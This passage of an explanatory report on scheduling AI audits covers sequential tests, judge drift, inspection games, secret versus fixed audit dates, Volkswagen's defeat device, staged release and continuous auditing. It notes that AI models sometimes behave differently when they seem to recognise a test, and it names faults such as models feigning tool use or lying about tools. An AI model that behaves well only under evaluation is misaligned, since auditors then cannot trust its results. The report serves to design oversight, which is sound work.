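Other tests, which work like a series of bets, stay valid however often the auditor looks at the results. Suppose the auditor starts with an imaginary $1 and bets against the claim that the failure rate is still 1%. Each failure doubles the money, and each success multiplies it by 0.98/0.99. If the rate really is 1%, the bets are fair, since 0.01 × 2 + 0.99 × (0.98/0.99) = 1. The chance of ever reaching $20 is then at most 1 in 20, so an auditor who reaches $20 can report a change at the 5% level. If the rate was 2% from the start, reaching $20 takes about 800 interactions.

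The logarithm of the money changes as the CUSUM score does, except that it can go below zero. Simple betting is therefore slow to find a fault that begins late. After 1,000 healthy interactions, the auditor typically has about 4 cents left and has to win back the loss before the bets can reveal a fault. Splitting the original dollar among bets that start on different dates reduces this problem.

Zhou and colleagues used such tests in audits where each result influences which case the auditor examines next. One audit covered a language model that extracts information about patients' social circumstances from clinical notes. The model agreed with human annotators 88% of the time overall, but its accuracy ranged from 58% to 100% across categories. The automated auditor learned to concentrate on the weak categories. Across the experiments, it sometimes needed only about 20 cases to show that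 a system had a weakness. Auditors that followed fixed sampling plans often passed simulated systems that had a weak subgroup.

All of these methods need a verdict on each case, and human verdicts are expensive. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) combines a few human labels with many automatic predictions. In a trial on question-answering models, false alarms stayed below the 15% target throughout, and real alarms came significantly sooner.

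The calculations above also treat interactions as independent. *Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) suggests that monitors should instead look for changes in how each result depends on earlier ones. A simpler precaution is to count each conversation once, so that ten failures in one conversation aren't treated as ten independent pieces of evidence.

### Fixed tests and real traffic

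More tests can't make up for poor coverage. Robustness to one kind of change doesn't establish robustness to others (Owotogbe, Nasiri and colleagues, 2026, *Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing*). For example, one company's version of the open-weight model Llama 3.3 70B was close to normal on knowledge questions but much worse than other companies' versions at multi-step reasoning (He, Wen and colleagues, 2026, *You Cannot Pick a Provider From the Price List*).

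A fixed set of difficult prompts can let an auditor detect a change with fewer tests. If the hiring tool fails 1% of ordinary applications but 20% of difficult ones, and an update doubles both rates, the auditor needs 2,300 ordinary applications per sample to detect the change, but only 80 difficult ones. However, the result on difficult applications doesn't show how many real applicants the fault affects. Kaur compared the prompts in two sets of safety tests with 9,089 real user questions, and found that the test prompts resembled each other about three times as closely as they resembled the real questions.

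OpenAI has tried using real traffic instead. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues took recent ChatGPT conversations, removed identifying details and had a new model write the next reply. They then compared the predicted rates of 20 kinds of misbehaviour with the rates after release. Some rates had risen or fallen by a factor of at least 1.5. For 13 of these changes, they also had predictions from a set of difficult prompts. Real traffic predicted the right direction for 12 of the 13, and the difficult prompts for 7.

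The predicted rates were less reliable. The largest error was for a fault called calculator hacking, in which the model makes a show of using web search as a calculator. This fault was 21 times as common after release as the simulation had predicted, mainly because the simulation didn't reproduce the real environment closely enough. Overall, the simulation predicted rates no better than assuming that every rate would stay the same, because many rates barely changed.

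Outside auditors rarely have access to a company's traffic. Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, repeated the method with about 100,000 public conversations from 2023 and 2024. The predictions were typically within a factor of three of the real rates. For faults related to agents' work, such as lying about tools, the errors were about 37 times as large as for other faults, probably because the old conversations contain little of that work. The rule of three applies here too, so a sample of 100,000 conversations has only a 95% chance of including a fault that occurs in 0.003% of conversations. An auditor therefore needs difficult prompts to find rare but serious faults, and real traffic to estimate how common the others are.

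### Averages and leaked tests

An average can hide a fault in a small group. Suppose the hiring tool wrongly rejects 1% of all applicants, and an update raises this to 21% for the tenth of applicants who have career gaps. The overall rate rises only to 3%. Detecting that rise takes about 770 applications per sample, but fewer than 50 are enough if they all come from applicants with career gaps. In Li's experiments, a monitor that tracked each topic separately sometimes found a mild drop in quality on a single topic, while a monitor that pooled all topics never did.

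Tracking more groups increases the chance of a false alarm. Li's monitor followed five measures of quality on six topics, or 30 combinations. To keep the overall chance of a false alarm at 10%, it raised an alarm only when the money from a bet had grown 300-fold, instead of 10-fold. The higher threshold makes the delay only about 2.5 times as long, because the delay grows with the logarithm of the threshold.

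Fixed tests also become less useful over time. Once a developer has trained a model on published test questions, intentionally or not, the model may pass them without being any better at similar questions. Kaur recommends that independent bodies keep some tests private. An auditor could also write new versions of old questions and compare the scores on both, since a large gap would suggest that the model had learned the old ones. But when an auditor replaces old questions, a change in the score may come from the new questions rather than the system. Running both sets on the same version of the system shows how much difference the questions make.

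### When the measuring instrument changes

A measured failure rate depends on the scoring as well as the system. If a judge misses half of all failures, 3,000 tests with no flagged failures support only the claim that the failure rate is below 1 in 500. If an update makes the judge wrongly flag 2% of good answers instead of 1%, the hiring tool will seem to have got worse even if it hasn't changed.

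Williams and colleagues settled the instructions for their AI judge before release and didn't change them afterwards. That helps, but an AI judge usually runs on a provider's model, which can change or disappear. When Li replaced one of Google's Gemini models with another as the judge, average scores for the same answers rose by up to 0.07 on a scale from 0 to 1. Keeping the same model but telling it to be stricter lowered some averages by as much as 0.23.

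To distinguish a change in the judge from a change in the system, Li used 200 saved answers with human ratings. The judge rescored one of them after every five new answers. A change in the system can't affect saved answers, so if their scores move, the judge must have changed. If only the scores for new answers fall, the system has probably got worse, or its users have started asking harder questions.

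With this method, Li's monitor detected the switch of judge in all 60 runs on one dataset and 50 of 60 on another, and never attributed the change to the system. That was a fairly easy test, because the new judge gave more generous scores and the monitor checked only for falls in quality. The stricter instructions were a harder test because they made the system look worse. In that test, the monitor correctly attributed the change to the judge in 110 of 120 runs on the first dataset and in every run on the second.

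The monitor has to detect a change in the judge from the saved answers before the new scores trigger an alarm about the system. With only 50 saved answers, and one rescored after every 20 new ones, it raised a false alarm about the system in 48 of 60 runs where only the judge had changed. A better arrangement cost about 64% as much as scoring everything with the expensive judge, and it detected only 41 of 60 real drops in quality on the first set of data.

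If both the judge and the system may have changed, the old judge or human reviewers have to score the new answers again. Saved answers also can't show the effect of changing the test prompts, because the system wrote those answers in response to the old prompts. To measure that effect, the auditor has to run the old and new prompts on the same version of the system, which is possible only while that version is still available.

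## Should the audited company know when the next check is?

A company that might cheat should know roughly how often to expect a check, but not the date. Evenly spaced checks are better for catching honest mistakes, and keeping the dates secret doesn't help there, because when an accidental fault occurs doesn't depend on the audit schedule. The calculations so far have treated all faults as accidents. Inspection games, a branch of game theory, deal with companies that adapt to the schedule.

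### How likely must a check be?

Suppose the hiring tool's supplier can save $10,000 in a month by secretly running a cheaper, less accurate model, and would lose $90,000 if an auditor found out. If the chance of a check that month is *p*, cheating brings in 10,000 × (1 − *p*) − 90,000 × *p* dollars on average. That is zero when *p* is 10%. In general, if breaking a rule gains *b* and getting caught costs *f*, cheating stops paying once the chance of a check reaches

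*b*/(*b* + *f*)

Avenhaus (2004), in *Applications of Inspection Games*, derives the same threshold for the chance of detection, which depends on both the chance of a check and the chance that it finds the cheaper model. If each check finds the cheaper model only half the time, the chance of a check must be 20% instead of 10%. The rule assumes that the supplier knows the odds and cares only about its average profit.

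Avenhaus applied a version of this game to ticket inspections on Munich's public transport. A passenger caught without a ticket pays the fine instead of the fare, so the threshold is the fare divided by the fine. With a fare of €2 and a fine of €40, inspectors would have to check 5% of passengers. Munich's real figures roughly fitted the rule, and under the model, fines should then cover the cost of inspection. But in 1997 the city treasurer complained that they covered only about half. One reason, according to Avenhaus, is that habitual fare dodgers often recognise the inspectors and avoid them. Because these passengers can see a check coming, inspecting at the threshold rate doesn't deter them.

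Companies also have to believe that the checks will happen. If every company complies, an auditor can save money by skipping checks, which gives companies a reason to cheat again. *Inspection games* (Avenhaus, von Stengel and Zamir, 2002) describes a remedy called inspector leadership, in which the inspector announces a strategy and commits to it. For example, an auditor can promise a 10% chance of a check every month without revealing which months it will check.

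### When the company knows the checks are over

Even random dates lose much of their effect if an auditor has only a few checks and the company can count them. Von Stengel (2014), in *Recursive Inspection Games*, works out the best plan for an inspector in this position.

Suppose the auditor has one check to use within twelve months, and the supplier can see when it happens. The supplier wants to cheat in one month, and would lose nine times as much if caught as it would gain by cheating. Under von Stengel's formula, if the check is still unused with *n* months left, including the current one, the auditor uses it that month with probability 1/(*n* + 9). This probability rises from about 5% in the first month to 9% in the eleventh. There is a 48% chance that the check is still unused in the twelfth month, when the auditor always uses it.

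The auditor delays the check because it deters cheating only until it happens. Von Stengel shows that if the inspector commits to this plan, the inspected party obeys the rules as long as inspections remain, and can cheat safely once none remain. Here, 52% of the time, the supplier gets a month when it can cheat safely.

Hiding the checks makes cheating much less profitable. If the supplier can't tell whether the check has happened, and each month is equally likely, cheating in any month carries an 8.3% risk of being checked. That is slightly too low to deter the supplier, but its average profit falls from 52% of the full gain to 17%. Two hidden checks in different months would raise the risk to 17% and make cheating unprofitable, whereas with two visible checks the supplier could still expect 22% of the gain.

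An outside auditor who tests an AI system through ordinary customer accounts can hide the checks if the supplier can't identify the test requests. An auditor who visits the supplier's office can't hide the visit, but can leave open whether they will return.

### Random checks or fixed dates?

Fixed inspection dates encourage window dressing, where a company makes an effort just before an inspection and relaxes afterwards. In *Random Inspections and Periodic Reviews*, Varas, Marinovic and Skrzypacz (2020) work out when this problem is serious enough to justify random checks.

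In their model, a company's quality is high or low and changes at random, but effort makes high quality more likely. An inspection reveals the quality to the public, and the company earns more when its reputation is good. Effort today pays off only if its effect lasts until the next inspection. The company therefore keeps making an effort if, at every moment,

average of e^(−(*r* + *λ*)*W*) ≥ *q*, where *q* = *k*(*r* + *λ*)/*λ*

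Here *W* is the wait until the next inspection, *r* is the interest rate, *λ* is the rate at which the effect of effort fades, and *k* is the cost of effort compared with the income from a perfect reputation.

With fixed dates, the condition is hardest to meet just after an inspection, when the next one is furthest away. The longest interval that still meets it is ln(1/*q*)/(*r* + *λ*). With random inspections, the next one is always equally likely to come soon, and an inspection rate of (*r* + *λ*)*q*/(1 − *q*) is enough to meet the condition.

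One of the paper's examples uses *k* = 0.2, *r* = 0.1 and *λ* = 1. With time measured in years, these values require fixed inspections at least every 16.5 months but random ones only once every 3.2 years on average, so the authority needs fewer than half as many inspections if they are random. If the effect of effort lasts about a month instead of a year (*λ* = 12), the company needs 7.6 fixed inspections a year or 3.1 random ones.

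Fixed dates work better when the authority mainly wants information. Just after an inspection it knows the company's quality, so a random inspection a week later would teach it little. Varas and colleagues find that fixed dates are also best when effort costs the company little, or when inspections are so cheap that an authority that values information will inspect too often for the company to relax.

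When information and incentives both matter, the best policy can combine a quiet period with random inspections. After inspecting a company, the authority doesn't inspect it again until the quiet period ends. It then inspects some companies immediately, and the rest face a constant chance of inspection from then on. With the numbers above and a quiet period of six months, it would inspect 21% of companies at the six-month mark and about 2.6% of the remaining ones each month after that.

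Varas and colleagues leave fines out of their model, and expect that limited fines would make fixed dates more attractive. They also assume that an inspection reveals quality perfectly. But the argument about window dressing seems to apply strongly to AI services. A restaurant needs hours to clean its kitchen, while a provider could switch from a cheap version of an AI model to a better one in minutes, just for the audit.

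A supplier gains less by behaving well only during audit week if the auditor can read earlier logs that the supplier can't alter. Fixed dates can also work better when companies can report their own breaches. *Relational enforcement* (Wagner and Knoepfle, 2021) finds that periodic inspections achieve the most compliance in that case. The inspector suspends these inspections while a reported breach lasts.

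Random timing delays the discovery of accidental faults. With a check every 91 days, the next check comes about 46 days after a fault begins, on average. If checks come completely at random with the same average frequency, the average delay is 91 days, because more faults begin in the long gaps than in the short ones. Choosing one random day in each quarter is a reasonable compromise, with an average delay of 53 days. However, a supplier that sees an early check would know that no more are coming that quarter, so the auditor should keep a small chance of a second one.

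### A simulation of twelve reports

In *A benchmark for strategic auditee gaming under continuous compliance monitoring*, Burnat and Davidson (2026) simulated a company that reports a score between 0 and 1 in each of twelve rounds. The rounds represent six years of the half-yearly reports that the EU's Digital Services Act requires from very large online platforms. The true score drifts a little at random. In an audited round, the auditor compares the reported score with the true one and raises an alarm if the gap is too big to be due to chance.

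The periodic auditor checks every third round, and the random auditor checks four rounds chosen at random. The table shows the average number of rounds, over 30 runs, before an audit catches a company that overstates its score by 0.05.

| What the company does | Periodic audits, dates public | Random audits, dates public | Random audits, dates private |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overstates every report | 2.0 | 1.3 | 1.3 |
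| Overstates only in rounds it knows are unaudited | Never | Never | Impossible without the dates |
| Guesses four audit dates and overstates in all other rounds | – | – | 2.1 |

Keeping audit dates secret stops a company from confining its misreporting to unaudited rounds. It doesn't help catch a company that misreports all the time, since the random auditor takes 1.3 rounds to do so whether or not the dates are public. The periodic auditor is slower only because its first audit comes in the third round.

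A company that knows the dates of the first audits can evade a rule that adds audits after a suspicious result. Burnat and Davidson tested two scheduled audits, followed by an audit in every later round if either found a gap above 0.04. A company that was honest in those two rounds never triggered the extra audits and misreported in the other ten.

Audits on private dates caught both kinds of misreporting in every run, but a more cautious company could sometimes avoid being caught. If it overstates only one report in twelve, four random audits miss it two times out of three. Whether it would take that risk depends on the penalty. The chance of an audit in any round is one in three, so by the simple rule above, cheating is no longer worthwhile once the penalty reaches twice the gain.

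Burnat and Davidson don't model gains, penalties or learning, so their simulation can't show which strategy a real company would choose. The data are synthetic, and Burnat and Davidson chose some of the numbers to bring out particular weaknesses. The simulated auditor also always knows the true score, which no real auditor does. The results are good evidence that a public schedule leaves this loophole open, but not evidence that companies use it.

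### Smaller samples and flexible definitions

A company can also get a false report through an audit by basing it on fewer cases. The auditor in the simulation allows for chance with a tolerance of

1.96 × √(*m*(1 − *m*)/*n*)

where *m* is the reported score and *n* is the number of people or cases behind it. For a score of 0.5, the tolerance is 0.031 with 1,000 cases and 0.098 with 100. Cutting the sample from 1,000 to 100 therefore lets an overstatement of 0.05 pass, however often the auditor checks. It also leaves 900 people out of the report.

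One remedy is to require a minimum sample size. When Burnat and Davidson made the periodic auditor reject any report based on fewer than 500 cases, the auditor caught the company at the first audit. Reporting 500 cases wouldn't have hidden the overstatement either, because the tolerance at that size is only about 0.044. But under this rule the auditor would also reject honest reports from companies that have only 100 cases. An auditor who can draw the sample from the company's full records avoids this problem, because the company no longer decides which cases count.

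A company can also inflate its score by choosing between definitions after seeing the results. In another test, the simulated company calculated its score in five slightly different ways each round and reported the highest, which raised its score by 0.045 on average in the audited rounds. Periodic audits took 2.7 rounds to catch this, or 4.2 when the auditor used a stricter threshold to limit false alarms over repeated audits. The hiring tool's supplier could do the same if it could decide who counts as a "qualified" applicant after seeing the results. Agreeing on the definition before the first report would prevent this.

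### Volkswagen's emissions software

Volkswagen's cars could detect an emissions test, so the company didn't need to know when one would take place. In a 2017 plea agreement with the US Department of Justice, Volkswagen admitted that its engineers had realised in 2006 that they couldn't design a diesel engine that would both meet new US limits on nitrogen oxides and attract enough customers. The engineers knew that the authorities tested cars on rollers in a laboratory, following published driving patterns, so they wrote software that detected those patterns and ran the emissions controls properly only during a test. According to the US Environmental Protection Agency's page *Learn About Volkswagen Violations*, the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides in normal driving.

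Volkswagen later made its cheating software better at recognising tests. In 2012 parts began to fail in some cars, and engineers suspected that the cars were staying in test mode on the road, which put stress on the exhaust system. They added the angle of the steering wheel as a further clue, since nobody turns the wheel during a laboratory test. Volkswagen installed this change in existing cars during maintenance and told customers and authorities that the 2014 update was an improvement.

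More laboratory tests would not have exposed Volkswagen's software, even on secret dates. Researchers at West Virginia University exposed it by measuring emissions on the road, where two of their three cars emitted up to about 40 times the limit. Volkswagen learned of the results in March 2014. Its staff gave the authorities false explanations until August 2015, when an employee ignored instructions and revealed that the cars behaved differently under test. By then, Volkswagen had sold most of the approximately 585,000 cars with this software that it sold in the US between 2009 and 2015.

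PBS reported that Volkswagen agreed to pay a $2.8 billion criminal penalty and $1.5 billion for civil claims. But a penalty deters only a company that expects to get caught. In the terms of the inspection game, Volkswagen's software reduced the power of each laboratory test (its chance of detecting a violation) almost to zero, so neither more of these tests nor a larger fine would have had much effect.

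AI models also sometimes behave differently when they appear to recognise a test. An auditor can disguise a test as ordinary use, as Zhu and colleagues did, and compare the results with those of the official test. A large difference would be a warning, as it was with Volkswagen's laboratory and road results.

### The case for giving notice

Some audits require the company's help. To examine a model's weights, an auditor may need a secure room, a working copy of the system and an engineer who can explain it. An auditor who arrives unannounced while that engineer is on holiday may find less than on an announced visit.

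US workplace-safety law makes room for such cases while treating surprise as normal. OSHA's *Advance notice of inspections*, a rule of the federal workplace-safety authority, forbids notice except in four situations:

- There is an imminent danger that the employer should remove at once.
- The inspection needs special preparations or works best outside business hours.
- Inspectors need particular staff or representatives to be present.
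- The area director decides that notice would make the inspection more effective and thorough.

Even then, inspectors normally give no more than 24 hours' notice. Anyone who warns an employer without permission risks a fine of up to $1,000 or six months in prison.

Twenty-four hours' notice may be too short for an audit of an AI system's code and records, but an auditor who gives more can still limit what the company gains from the warning. The auditor can announce the visit without announcing the tests, and ask for logs from before the notice. A provider with only a day to prepare can still switch to a better model, but it can't easily rewrite three months of records if it has already lodged copies elsewhere.

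Fairness is another reason to give notice. A surprise test during a server failure could make a sound system look faulty, and a company without the right staff present may be unable to explain an odd result. If one supplier gets a month to prepare and its competitor gets a day, their results aren't comparable. However, an auditor can address much of this after a surprise test by giving the company time to respond and repeating the test before publishing anything.

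Companies may also suspect that an auditor has singled them out. To address this, the auditor could pick the year's audit dates at random, leave a sealed list of them with a third party and open it at the end of the year. The company would know the criteria, the minimum sample and the average number of checks from the start, and could confirm afterwards that the auditor had kept to the list.

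## Should checks follow the calendar, each change, or run all the time?

Checking after each change finds a faulty update soonest, but only if someone knows about the change. Continuous monitoring can catch unannounced changes, but only in behaviour that someone knows how to measure. Calendar checks are slower, but they can find faults that no update caused and no monitor measures. Software companies and auditors have combined these approaches for decades, and recent proposals for AI also combine them.

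### Testing every change to software

Programmers use regression tests to check that what worked before a change still works after it. If a payroll program calculated a salary correctly yesterday, it should get the same figure after today's edit. Many teams run thousands of these tests automatically and block any edit that fails one. According to Rao and colleagues, software developers were settling on this kind of built-in checking by 2008, and similar tools for machine learning followed. These tools do only a small part of the checking an advanced AI system needs.

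Because a language model's answers vary, a regression test has to measure a failure rate, and detecting a rise from a known 1% to 2% takes about 1,000 tests. A team that checks each of 20 changes a week would need 20,000 tests a week, and at the usual 5% significance level it would block about one harmless change a week. Running that many tests may be practical if a program can judge the answers, but probably not if people have to.

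Engineers save work by analysing what a change can affect. If only the holiday calculator uses a piece of code, they can rerun just the holiday tests after editing it. This also works for some parts of an AI system. For example, a new program for reading PDF files shouldn't affect applicants who type their details into a form. But the model processes the whole system prompt before every answer, so a new instruction can affect any answer. Anthropic's 100-word limit for Claude Code, for instance, affected quality as well as length. After a change to the model or its prompt, it is safest to rerun every test.

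### Staged release and automatic rollback

Some faults appear only in real use, so companies often give a new version to a small share of users first, perhaps 1%, and compare their results with everyone else's before increasing the share. If a measurement crosses a preset limit, software can automatically return everyone to the old version (a rollback). A false alarm then does little more than delay the update, so the limit can be stricter than for an alarm that starts a $20,000 investigation.

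Staged release helps most when people need time to respond. Suppose a service handles a million requests a day, and an update raises its failure rate from 1% to 2%. If the company needs 1,000 answers from the new version to notice the increase, about 10 of them will be extra failures, whether 1% of users have the update or all of them do. But if engineers then take a day to confirm the problem, a full release causes another 10,000 failures, while a 1% release causes 100.

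A partial rollout is less useful for a small service. If the hiring tool scores 100 applicants a day and a tenth of them go to the new version, collecting 1,000 results takes 100 days. The employer could instead score every applicant with both versions and use only the old scores, which takes 10 days and exposes nobody to the new version's mistakes. This is harder with an agent, because two versions can't both send the same email.

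A staged release can also miss a fault if the company measures the wrong thing or its measurements are too noisy, as happened to OpenAI and Anthropic in 2025. A rollback doesn't undo what the faulty version has already done, such as turning applicants away or saving bad notes in an agent's memory.

### Auditing one date or a whole period

Companies run these tests on their own products, and an outside auditor can check whether they do. SOC 2, a type of report common among cloud companies, works this way. An independent accountant examines a company's controls, the rules and systems it uses to keep its service secure and, if the company chooses, to protect things such as availability and privacy.

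A Type I report covers whether the controls are suitably designed on one date. A Type II report also covers whether they worked over a period, usually three to twelve months. Suppose a company requires two engineers to approve every change. For a Type I report, the accountant confirms that the rule exists and that the company has set up its software to apply it. For a Type II report, the accountant also samples changes from the period and looks for the approvals.

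If the company made thousands of changes and 10% skipped approval, a random sample of 25 has a 93% chance of including at least one unapproved change. If only 2% skipped it, the chance is 40%. The report also covers only a past period, so customers who need assurance for the months since then often get a "bridge letter", in which the company itself states whether its controls have changed.

Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025) point out in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* that AI developers already publish SOC 2 reports and similar security certifications. They found little evidence that outside assurance extends to how these companies govern themselves or whether they follow their own safety frameworks. SOC 2 doesn't test whether a model is fair or honest either.

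FedRAMP, the US government's programme for approving cloud services, has long combined several schedules. Under its older rules, it requires evidence monthly, yearly, every three years and as needed. Its *Continuous Monitoring Playbook* brings together the guidance on vulnerability scans, annual assessments and significant changes.

FedRAMP is replacing monthly scans for security weaknesses with continuous management based on risk. According to the consultancy Elevate Consult, the new rules become mandatory for every certified service on 7 December 2026, earlier than planned. Providers that need more time have until 7 March 2027 under a corrective plan, and lose their certification if they miss that date. A related set of rules, FedRAMP's *Collaborative Continuous Monitoring*, encourages automated monitoring but leaves each agency to decide whether to keep using a service. On FedRAMP's newer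 "20x" route, these rules have applied to new certifications since 4 July 2026 and will apply to existing ones from January 2027.

This is a useful precedent for AI, but security scanning is easier. Scanners mostly look for known weaknesses in known software, and nobody has a comparable list of the ways a language model can treat people badly.

### Continuous auditing, from accounting to AI

In 1989 the accounting researchers Michael Groomer and Uday Murthy proposed building small audit programs into a company's database software. The programs could record every payment above an employee's limit as it went through, so auditors could review the exceptions promptly instead of sampling old records months later. Two years later, Miklos Vasarhelyi and Fern Halper described a system at AT&T Bell Laboratories that compared figures from a large billing system with expected values and alerted auditors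 to differences.

Matti Minkkinen and colleagues applied continuous auditing to AI in 2022. Gomez and colleagues report that Minkkinen's team argued it can keep pace with an AI system as the system changes. The team also warned of an infinite regress, because the automatic audit tools need oversight too.

An accountant can tell from a single payment whether it is above the limit, but one rejected job application seldom shows whether a hiring tool is biased. A continuous audit of the tool therefore has to combine many cases and accept some false alarms.

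There is little direct evidence on whether continuous auditing of AI finds more faults than periodic auditing. Knoblauch and Shrestha (2025) tried one method of continuous auditing on a system that answers questions about medical images. A trial on one system can show that a method works, but it is weaker evidence that the method finds more faults than a yearly audit would. Gomez and colleagues call continuous auditing the least mature of the options they compare, but they base their comparison on professional standards and reasoning rather than counts of faults found. A better test would be to plant faults in one system and give a continuous and a periodic audit the same budget to find them.

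To run checks all the time, a company has to build and maintain monitoring software, protect the sensitive data it collects, and find people with skills that internal audit teams often lack. But its staff spend less time answering auditors' requests for logs and reports.

### The ETSI cycle

ETSI (2026), one of the three official European standards bodies, published a detailed method for continuous auditing of AI in January 2026, arguing that audits at a single point in time are no longer sufficient. The cycle in ETSI's *Continuous Auditing Based Conformity Assessment for AI-enabled systems* (2026) works as follows:

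1. The company lists the requirements for its system, from laws, standards, contracts and its own policies. If they conflict, the law comes first.
2. For each requirement, the company identifies the risks and chooses a metric, a threshold and how often to measure. It has to justify the threshold. All this goes into a file that software can read and use to run the assessment.
3. A trigger starts a round of assessment. Planned triggers include set dates and system updates, and reactive ones include a fall in performance or a security anomaly. Deploying a new model always starts a round.
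4. Software collects evidence, such as logs, settings and sample answers, and calculates the metrics.
5. The software compares the results with the thresholds and produces a report that links each finding to its requirement and evidence.
6. The company or an outside body issues, adjusts or revokes the system's conformity status. If something needs repair, the next round shows whether the repair worked.

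The specification includes two invented examples.

| Step | Assistant for support tickets | Sales forecaster |
|---|---|---|
| Requirement | No readable personal data in answers or logs | Detect and deal with major shifts in the data |
| Metric | Share of answers and log entries containing personal data | Population stability index, a measure of how far data have shifted |
| Threshold | At most 0.5% | At most 0.20 |
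| Frequency | Weekly and at each deployment | Daily and at each deployment |
| Evidence kept for | 180 days | 365 days |
| Result | 0.3% | 0.27, above the threshold for three days running |
| Status | Conformant | Temporarily non-conformant; retraining due in eight days |

The support assistant passes, but the example report doesn't say how many answers and log entries the 0.3% is based on. If the software found personal data in 3 out of 1,000, the true rate could be as high as about 0.8%. The company would need a sample of nearly 4,000 with the same 0.3% rate to be 95% confident that the true rate is below 0.5%. The specification does require companies to identify sources of uncertainty, but this example shows how easily readers can miss them when a system's status is "conformant".

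The audited company also leads the choice of metrics and thresholds, runs the measurements and supplies the evidence. An outside auditor may verify those choices, but a company can also assess itself and record its own status with no independent check.

Knoblauch's *Continuous Auditing Based Conformity Assessment*, an earlier presentation of the method, acknowledged that parts of it need manual work, that turning requirements into metrics can be subjective, and that some aspects of quality can't be measured at all. A company could meet every threshold and still have a serious fault in one of those areas.

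ETSI lets a company include a supplier's conformity status among its own measurements, which could help customers who depend on someone else's model. If the hiring tool's supplier took part, the employer's software could look up that status automatically and respond when it changed.

### Different schedules for different parts

Brundage and colleagues propose matching each check to how fast its subject changes.

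| What the auditor examines | Proposed schedule |
|---|---|
| Governance, safety culture, security, incident response | A deep review once or twice a year |
| Training runs, releases, incidents | A review after each event |
| Answers through the API, configuration, patterns of use | Continuous automatic monitoring |

They add that the schedule should depend on how much risk there is and how much confidence people need in the result. One lead auditor would combine the evidence from all three, which matters because a fault can involve more than one of them. For example, a monitor might detect that a model has started giving dangerous advice, when the cause is that a manager let the team skip a safety test.

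In their proposal, an audit certificate would be valid only while its assumptions hold. It would list the model version, the safety settings, how the company offers the model to users, and which changes count as material. After a material change, the auditor would flag or downgrade the certificate until a review is complete. Some certificates could also expire on a fixed date. Certification in information security and aviation already works similarly, but AI companies may change their systems far more often.

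The cost of deep audits is another reason to combine schedules. Brundage and colleagues estimate, with very high uncertainty, that their lightest level of audit costs $300,000–600,000 and the next $1 million or more. The two highest levels, which need continuous access, could cost several million dollars a year. Suppose a service develops one fault a year, each undetected fault costs $200,000 a day, and a deep audit costs $450,000. If deep audits were the only checks, the square-root rule would put them about 40 days apart. Some would take longer than that to complete, so cheaper checks have to cover the time between them.

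Gomez and colleagues reach similar conclusions about internal audit, in which a company's own staff or contractors examine its controls and report to its board. (Brundage and colleagues don't consider this independent enough on its own.)

| Schedule | Best suited to | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly | Governance and stable systems | Findings may go out of date months before the next audit |
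| Half-yearly or quarterly | Models and fast-changing controls, especially after serious incidents | Takes time away from safety and engineering work |
| Unscheduled | Incidents and sudden changes | Gives limited assurance and burdens teams that are already busy |
| Continuous | Logs, access controls and similar records | Is expensive to set up and technically difficult |

A company also has to keep its audit plan up to date. Professional standards require internal auditors to reassess the risks behind the plan at least once a year, and the accompanying guidance recommends a review every quarter. Even a quarterly review may be slow for AI. In August 2025 Anthropic reported that people were still closely directing the cyberattacks that used its model. By November it had disclosed a state-sponsored campaign carried out mostly by AI.

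Unscheduled reviews can be slow too. Gomez and colleagues describe "rapid" reviews that take six to eight weeks. Google redirected requests for Gemini 3.7 Flash after eight weeks, so a review that began at launch might have finished just as the model went out of use.

### Changes that nobody announces

A review after each change can't catch changes the auditor doesn't hear about. Brundage and colleagues want companies to tell auditors about upcoming changes, but the contracts that Facchini read don't guarantee customers any notice. A developer can also fail to notice a change to its own system. When an update restored Grok's old instructions in July 2025, a trigger based on planned edits to the prompt might not have prompted a review.

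The hourly tests described earlier can provide some of the missing triggers, but they wouldn't reveal that an agent's memory had filled with bad examples or that applicants had started writing with AI.

A calendar check limits how long such faults can last. Suppose triggered checks find 80% of the hiring tool's faults within two days. Without any other check, the remaining 20% could last indefinitely. If the employer adds a quarterly check that never misses a fault, those 20% last about 46 days on average, and the average for all faults is 11 days. With the quarterly check alone, the average for all faults would be 46 days.

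### How big a change should trigger a review?

Financial auditors have established ways of deciding which errors are large enough to matter. According to Brundage and colleagues, there is no such consensus on which changes to an AI system should require a new certificate. (How the law treats this question is a matter for the next section.)

If every small edit counts, the certificate will rarely be valid. Suppose changes arrive at random, *r* a week on average, and each review takes *R* weeks. The certificate is valid only when there has been no material change in the last *R* weeks, which is true for a share of the time equal to

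e^(−*rR*)

With one material change a week and reviews that take three weeks, the certificate is valid 5% of the time. If only one change in ten counts as material, the share rises to 74%. With one material change a week and reviews that take one day, it is 87%.

But if only large changes trigger a review, many small changes can add up to a large one without being reviewed. Under ETSI's specification, for example, people approve the assessment method again only after "significant changes", a term its list of definitions does not include.

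Suppose each of ten updates raises the hiring tool's rate of wrongful rejections by a tenth of a percentage point, from 1% to 2% in total. Detecting the first increase takes about 163,000 tests of each version, so a regression test would almost certainly miss it. Detecting the total increase by comparing the version after the tenth update with the original takes only about 2,300 tests of each. The employer should therefore compare every new version with the last one that passed a full audit, as well as with the previous version.

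The same applies to changes in who uses the system. The population stability index in ETSI's second example adds up, over all groups,

(new share − old share) × ln(new share / old share)

Suppose nurses make up 10% of the hiring tool's applicants, and their share grows by 2 percentage points a month. If each month is compared with the one before, the index never exceeds 0.005, far below the threshold of 0.20. It passes the threshold in the ninth month if the comparison is with the original 10%.

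ETSI's example compares new data with the original training data, so it would catch this. But the planned repair is to retrain the model on recent data, which would then presumably become the new baseline. The index would fall close to zero even if the retrained model treated some people worse than before. An auditor who wants to know how much the system has changed since the last audit needs to keep the old baseline too.

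### More alarms than people can handle

Somebody has to investigate what the monitors find. An hourly test at the 5% level produces 438 false alarms a year. If each takes two days to investigate, that is full-time work for about four people.

Delays start to grow before the staff are fully occupied. Suppose an analyst can resolve five alarms a week on average, and both the arrival of alarms and the time spent on each vary at random. If four alarms arrive a week, the average time from arrival to resolution is about a week. At 4.5 a week it is two weeks, and at 4.9 it is ten. A company that adds monitors without adding analysts may therefore detect serious faults later than before. It could reduce this problem by handling the most dangerous alarms first, or by rolling back an update before investigating.

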